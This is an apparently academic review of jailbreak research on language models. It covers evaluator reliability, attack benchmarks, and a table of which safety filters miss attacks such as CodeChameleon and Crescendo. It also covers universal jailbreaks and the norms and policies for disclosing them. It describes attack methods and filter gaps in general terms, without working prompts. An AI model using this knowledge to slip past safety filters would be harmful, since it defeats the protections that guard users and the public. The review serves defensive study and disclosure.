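In *JailMeter* (Findings of ACL 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested evaluators on harder cases. They applied 11 attacks to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded answers that contained a refusal phrase. They labelled 330 of the remaining answers, counting an attack as successful only if the model understood the original question and answered it completely and clearly. Eight existing evaluators agreed with these labels 29% to 81% of the time.

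Accuracy is a poor measure of an evaluator on this data. The published figures imply that only 73 of the 330 answers were successes, so an evaluator that labeled every answer a failure would be 78% accurate. One method, built on Llama Guard, reached 78% accuracy but identified none of the successes.

Huang and colleagues' own evaluator, JailMeter, was 97% accurate. It splits an answer into small units and extracts those that bear on the original question. Two language-model agents then score the extract for relevance, $s_{rel}$, and conciseness, $s_{con}$, and the program revises it until the combined score

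$$s_{rel} - \beta\,(1 - s_{con})$$

stops improving or it reaches a limit on rounds. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for padding. A last agent judges only the extract, so it never sees the role-play or filler that the attack added. That agent alone, reading whole answers, was 88% accurate.

One reason for the 97% is that the same team wrote the labelling rule and built an evaluator to follow it. The rule is also strict, since an incomplete answer can still help someone do harm. But the test exposes a common mistake, where some attacks reword or break up a request so much that the model answers a different question. When Huang and colleagues re-tested the 11 attacks with a smaller version of JailMeter, several had success rates well below those in their original papers. They attribute much of the drop to these changes in meaning.

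### What happens when many attacks meet the same defences

Most attack papers compare a new method with only a few older ones. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., ACL 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, and then tried the attacks against eight defences. Some of the most successful attacks were also among the easiest to stop. These alter a known jailbreak by random or evolutionary search, and their prompts resemble one another enough for a defence to recognise.

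*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), an earlier version with eight models, reports that the strongest attack succeeded on 85% of questions on average and that no defence stopped every attack. The highest success rate for any attack was 88% on Llama-3 and 55% on the later Llama-3.1.

The absolute rates are probably too high. Requests to Llama-2 had a success rate of 31% with no attack, whereas Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam measured 1.5% for plain AdvBench requests. The two studies used different questions, but the evaluator probably explains part of the gap. When Huang and colleagues tested the JailbreakRadar judge on 330 answers, it counted about 305 (92%) as successes, while the human labels counted 72 (22%).

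Chu and colleagues had found 95% agreement between their judge and human annotators on 640 randomly chosen answers. The two results are compatible because a random sample includes plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and Huang and colleagues had removed them. Huang and colleagues also required a complete answer and ran the judge on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4.

The attacks also got different numbers of attempts. Chu and colleagues normally judged one answer per prompt, but for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, they generated 50 answers per question and counted a success if any of them qualified. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of qualifying, the success rate would be 39%.

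### Adding safety filters

A commercial chat system usually has more protection than the model's own training. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue in Findings of ACL 2026 that earlier tests overestimated the practical danger because they left out filters. With a filter on both sides of the model, the user receives

$$\text{Filter}\big(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P))\big)$$

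where $P$ is the prompt. The attack has to pass the first filter, get a harmful answer from the model and then get that answer past the second filter.

Xin and colleagues tested ten attacks on seven models with six filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, such as the history of bomb technology. The table shows how the filters handled these plain requests and two of the attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task, and Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates over a conversation. "Let through" means the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

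| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | CodeChameleon let through | Crescendo let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 77% | 5% | 47% | 22% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 21% | 4% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0% | 52% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 100% | 3% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% | 1% |

PromptGuard stopped both attacks completely, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Xin and colleagues got more informative results using o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a filter. It let through 1% of each attack and flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Those requests deliberately touched on dangerous subjects, so ordinary users would probably see fewer mistakes. Using o3 to check a conversation cost about one cent.

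The other filters had large gaps. GradSafe caught nearly all the Crescendo attempts and none of the CodeChameleon ones, while InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon attempt and missed half of the Crescendo ones. A developer who picked one of these filters after testing it on a single attack could badly overestimate its protection.

The share let through includes attempts that the model itself refused, so it is not the same as the share of successful attacks. Some figures in the 2025 preprint also contradict each other. For one attack on GPT-4o, PromptGuard flags 99% of the prompts but lets 29% of the attempts through. Because of errors like this, small differences between filters deserve little weight, but the errors don't undermine the strong results for o3, which hold across models and attacks.

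### Why current models still fail

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) reported that research by one of them had found universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four unnamed frontier models. The research found tens to hundreds of these jailbreaks by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks.

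This is consistent with the finding that filters catch nearly every known attack, because the two studies measured different things. Xin and colleagues measured how often filters catch particular published attacks, most of which were designed to overcome a model's refusals rather than get past a filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report whether a search could find any method that works. A searcher can discard whatever the safeguards block and try another combination. With enough combinations to try, a system that blocks 99% of them can still have many working jailbreaks, each of which works for a wide range of requests.

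Because the criterion is "at least one filter", an attack that five of the six filters miss still counts as detectable. A company, however, cannot know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, and it has to choose filters that its customers will tolerate, which rules out anything like PromptGuard.

Average resistance seems to be improving. Huang and colleagues ran their 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer releases. They also found that small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to give a useful answer, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that a model is safe.

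### The dispute over small gains

In a 2025 post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Javier Rando argues that jailbreak research has become a contest for higher scores, like the one around the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. He says the typical paper takes models with a known weakness and shows that a variant of a known attack does 5% better. He thinks a jailbreak paper at a main conference should instead reveal a new kind of weakness, break a defence that its makers call robust, or explore a new kind of system. Another fictional scenario or encoding would not qualify. As evidence that small improvements matter little, he points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG attack and ignore its slightly better successors.

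Wan and colleagues did that in 2026, and their results strengthen the complaint. Their evaluators differed by almost six points on identical answers, so a five-point gain may not be real. Using the same evaluator for both attacks doesn't fully solve the problem, because an evaluator can favour the style of answer that one attack produces. The filter results do show that testing with many different attacks is useful, but they are a stronger reason to develop new kinds of attack than new versions of old ones.

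Rando added three replies that colleagues had made to the post. One was that researchers can't easily judge the impact of their own work and tend to think their paper is the exception, so reviewers should help decide. He agreed, but still thought such criticism encourages people to reflect before starting a project.

Another argument was that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepted this too, but argued that the same people would learn just as much useful knowledge by working on more promising problems. Neither side offers data, and the question is hard to settle because nobody can observe what those researchers would otherwise have done.

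The last reply was that the field may be making progress, since deployed systems are getting harder to break. Rando agreed that they are, but credited most of the improvement to closed products with many components. He wrote that every system had still been broken in some way, and that growing secrecy makes it harder to find out why a defence works. The 2026 results fit this view fairly well. Published attacks do worse against newer models and good filters, but a determined search still found universal jailbreaks in half of the frontier models it covered.

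## What should authors do before they publish an attack?

The trigger paper and the persuasion study differ greatly in what they released. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues printed the trigger that drew racist text from GPT-2, linked to their code and pointed readers to a public online demo where they could try their own inputs. They put a warning about offensive content at the top of the paper, but they included no ethics section and did not mention telling OpenAI. They asked who is responsible when a model produces such text from a seemingly harmless input, but left the question for future work.

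Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their persuasion attack before publishing it in 2024. They released their taxonomy of techniques, offered the attack prompts only to researchers who applied for them, and withheld the model that generated the prompts. In their ethics statement, they justify publishing the attack by pointing out that the "grandma exploit" was already public. They add that the prompts printed in the paper may no longer work, because the developers already knew about the attack.

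The targets explain part of the difference. GPT-2 had no refusal training to get around, while GPT-4 was a commercial product that people could use to do harm. Withholding the prompt-writing model probably gave only limited protection, since other researchers partly repeated the experiment the following year.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have a standard procedure for publishing flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor (whoever is responsible for the product). The vendor gets a limited time to fix it, often on a schedule both sides have agreed on. The vendor, the researcher or both then publish the flaw, with advice for people who still need to protect themselves.

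If the vendor no longer exists, or the same flaw affects many vendors, the researcher can go to a computer emergency response team, or CERT. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how the best-known one, the CERT Coordination Center, has since 1988 taken in reports, arranged fixes with all the affected vendors and published an advisory once the fixes are out. As a result, no single vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

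Publication is part of this procedure because defenders need the details too. As Lent and colleagues argue, attackers have a strong motive to turn even a brief description into a working attack, while defenders are busy with other duties and benefit from code they can run against their own systems. Secrecy is hard to maintain and gives a false sense of security. Someone else may find the same flaw, so a researcher who stays silent can also leave users exposed.

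Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. They take this as a reason to help defenders quickly. It is at least as good a reason to tell the vendor before publishing, because a vendor who learns of a flaw from the paper may have less than a day to respond.

### Eighty papers and no declared disclosure

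To see how far language researchers follow these norms, Lent and colleagues read 80 ACL Anthology papers published from 2019 to 2024. They searched for "security" alongside terms for particular kinds of attack, and recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, mentioned misuse, declared coordinated disclosure or came with code. The table totals their published annotations. A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted in a model, usually through its training data. Data reconstruction means recovering private text from a model or its internal representations.

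| Subject | Papers | Discuss ethics | Mention misuse | No usable code | Declare coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 33 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Backdoors | 33 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Data reconstruction | 14 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 80 | 39 | 30 | 29 | 0 |

Just over half of the papers (41) did not discuss ethics. Papers on backdoors were much more likely to discuss ethics than papers on adversarial examples, the kind of attack closest to jailbreaks. Authors also disagreed about what counts as a risk. Some who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse their work, while others warned that attackers could study a defence to get around it.

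The 29 papers without usable code (36%) include some with broken links or empty repositories. In the annotations, half of the 30 papers that only proposed a defence had no usable code, compared with 12 of the 44 that only presented an attack. Lent and colleagues do not discuss this difference. If the purpose of openness is to help defenders, defence papers should be more likely than attack papers to have usable code.

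The zero for coordinated disclosure is weaker evidence of negligence than it seems. The survey could count only what authors wrote down, so it missed any private email that they didn't mention. Most of the papers also dealt with models that anyone can download, such as BERT and RoBERTa, or with small models that the researchers had trained themselves. The self-trained models had no outside developer to notify. Lent and colleagues think coordinated disclosure still applies to BERT and RoBERTa, because Google and Meta distribute official versions that many people use. But neither company can repair the copies that others have already downloaded.

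The sample also missed at least one paper whose authors did notify developers. The 80 papers include the 2019 trigger paper but not the persuasion study, which appeared at ACL 2024, within the survey's period. "Jailbreak" was not a search term. (The survey does list a 2024 paper by a Zeng and others, but it is about a defence against backdoors.) The survey therefore shows only that declared disclosure was rare. Its strongest evidence is that even the authors who worked with OpenAI's proprietary models did not say whether they had told the company.

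### Advice and obstacles

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and to say in the paper that they did so. For an open model without an obvious contact, they suggest raising an issue on the site that hosts it or writing to its authors. They want researchers to release code where appropriate, and those who withhold it to explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

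Before running experiments, researchers should weigh the harm a study could cause against the harm of not doing it, and design the study accordingly. One team in the sample, for example, planted fake private records in a model's training data and then tested whether it could extract them, so no real person's data was at risk. General checklists help little with these decisions. An earlier one for language research includes the question of whether anyone could use the work to harm or manipulate people, and for an attack paper the answer is nearly always yes.

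English appears in 97% of the papers, though other researchers have shown that requests in less widely used languages can get past a model's safeguards. Lent and colleagues want researchers to test more languages and to seek the consent of the communities that speak them. They admit that these aims can conflict, because waiting for consent may leave speakers exposed for longer.

Coordinated disclosure fits language models less well than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but a weakness in a model may come from its training as a whole, and retraining can be too expensive. Lent and colleagues compare this with the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large public set of images. Its creators took the dataset offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the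 risk. A warning was still useful because it let them make that choice knowingly.

Developers cannot completely fix a model with open weights, because they can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. Disclosure is also harder when an attack affects many models. Reviewers expect attacks on many models, and recent jailbreak studies have covered as many as 15. Running the same program on another model takes little effort, but each developer needs a separate report and perhaps weeks of correspondence.

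These obstacles limit what a developer can do with a report more than they weaken the reasons to send one. If a new attack works on a product in use, emailing the developer and delaying publication by a few weeks is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. The case for doing this is much weaker when the target is an old research model that nobody maintains.

### What ACL requires

ACL's publication ethics policy, by Cahill and colleagues, now requires authors who have found a new way to make a model behave harmfully to try to contact its developers before publishing the weakness anywhere. They must wait at least 30 days after giving notice before they first publish it, including as a preprint. The 30 days can overlap with peer review, so authors who notify developers when they submit are delayed only if they want to post a preprint straight away.

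Authors must also document whom they contacted, how and on which dates, and when they received any reply. Simply stating that they informed the developers is no longer enough. A paper on a new weakness without this documentation may breach the policy, and ACL can respond to breaches with a public correction or, in rare cases, a retraction.

The rule covers only specific, previously unpublished techniques that elicit a harm. It doesn't cover a model that gives dangerous answers to plain requests, and it doesn't seem to cover a study that only compares known attacks. ACL may also exempt work published before the rule took effect on April 25, 2025, such as the trigger paper and the persuasion study.

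Leon Derczynski co-wrote both the policy and the survey by Lent and colleagues, yet the policy's minimum is half the shorter period the survey recommends. Authors can comply without getting an answer or a fix. The policy also gives no guidance on open weights or on studies of many models, the cases Lent and colleagues found hardest.

The form that authors fill in does not mention the disclosure rule. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* that Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) completed for their study of safety filters contains questions that ACL 2026 selected from the longer ACL Rolling Review form. Only two are mandatory for every submission: whether the authors described the limitations of their work and discussed its potential risks. Others concern data, experiments, human participants and AI assistance, but none concerns notifying developers. An author could therefore complete the form honestly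 without learning of the rule, and a reviewer who relied on the form would have no reason to ask for the documentation.

### A stricter model from computer security

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires every submission to its 2026 meeting to include an appendix called "Ethical Considerations", according to its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025). The chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. Authors must identify everyone whom the research or its publication could affect, describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them, and explain why they decided to go ahead. Under the guidelines, precedent is not a sufficient defence, and the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish.

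Authors who have found a vulnerability must state whom they told and what happened as a result. USENIX expects them to notify the responsible parties as soon as they discover the flaw, and may reject a paper if they have not done so by submission and give no convincing reason for waiting. ACL authors can send the first notice after submitting.

At submission, USENIX also requires authors to share the data and code needed to evaluate their work. They can withhold material to keep others from using an attack before defences are in place, but they must explain the omission. They can also ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the first day of the conference.

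The simplest improvement ACL could make would be to add a checklist question about whom the authors notified, when, and with what result. The policy already requires authors to record most of this, so answering would add little work.

### Can developers receive a report?

Authors who want to notify a company before they publish may find no public channel for doing so. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Among companies that provide models, just 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities or included AI products in the scope of their policies.

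A company with a reporting channel may still not accept reports of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks were eligible under only three of the 11 policies that mentioned them. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of familiar security failures involving AI, such as one customer gaining access to another's data.

Some reasons for excluding jailbreaks are practical. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks entirely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly. Eight companies, including OpenAI, instead provided a separate way to report AI problems, such as a form or an email address, but offered no reward for these reports.

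Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, are more critical of the leading developers. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

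These agreements do more than delay publication. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. ACL authors therefore have a good reason to avoid these programmes, since reporting an attack through one could prevent them from publishing the paper.

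An ordinary email leaves the author free to publish, but may achieve nothing else. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This email would have met ACL's requirement to attempt contact.

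Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that one company may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. They suspect that companies understate severity because admitting to a universal jailbreak harms their reputation, but they do not compare actual grades. In Gleave's experience, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

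Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is not the right solution. It relies instead on feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, neither of which lets a researcher describe an attack method or guarantees a response. They also argue that fixes need not take long, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

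Google is probably right that the underlying problem will take years to fix, since blocking one class of jailbreaks does not make a model immune to the next. But that is a reason to keep a channel open for reporting jailbreaks. Software companies cannot remove every bug either, and they still accept reports of the ones that people find.

### New channels and release rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their severity criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. They say non-disclosure agreements should protect full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected developers. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected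 developer at once and publish how long fixes take.

Anthropic has already adopted some of this for cyberattacks. Its Cyber Jailbreak programme, which covers Claude Fable 5, pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies about it and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has also published a scale for rating how severe these jailbreaks are, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme to outside pressure. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government had cut off access to it, reportedly because of a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks remained closed. The cyber programme suggests that the company could open that one too, although details of a weapons jailbreak may be more dangerous to share.

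Researchers who don't know whom to contact can use FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that a group from six US universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, so a team that studies 15 models might not have to find 15 separate contacts. The tool is still at an early stage, and it will work only if developers respond to the reports.

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released only part of its jailbreak test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) includes the scoring rules, overall results for each of eight open models and average results for each type of harm. It leaves out the attack prompts, templates and code, partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could train their models to pass a public test. Since nobody can take back a published result, the team judged each release by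 the worst harm it could realistically cause.

They also held back each model's results for particular harms, such as weapons, because they could not yet give reliable margins of error. Before publication, they showed preliminary results to outside experts. They have also contributed advice on disclosure to a forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

This approach makes the results harder to check. Approved auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code, but everyone else has to trust them. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs to keep its questions secret, but it would be harder to justify for an ordinary attack paper, whose readers need enough detail to test the claim and build a defence.
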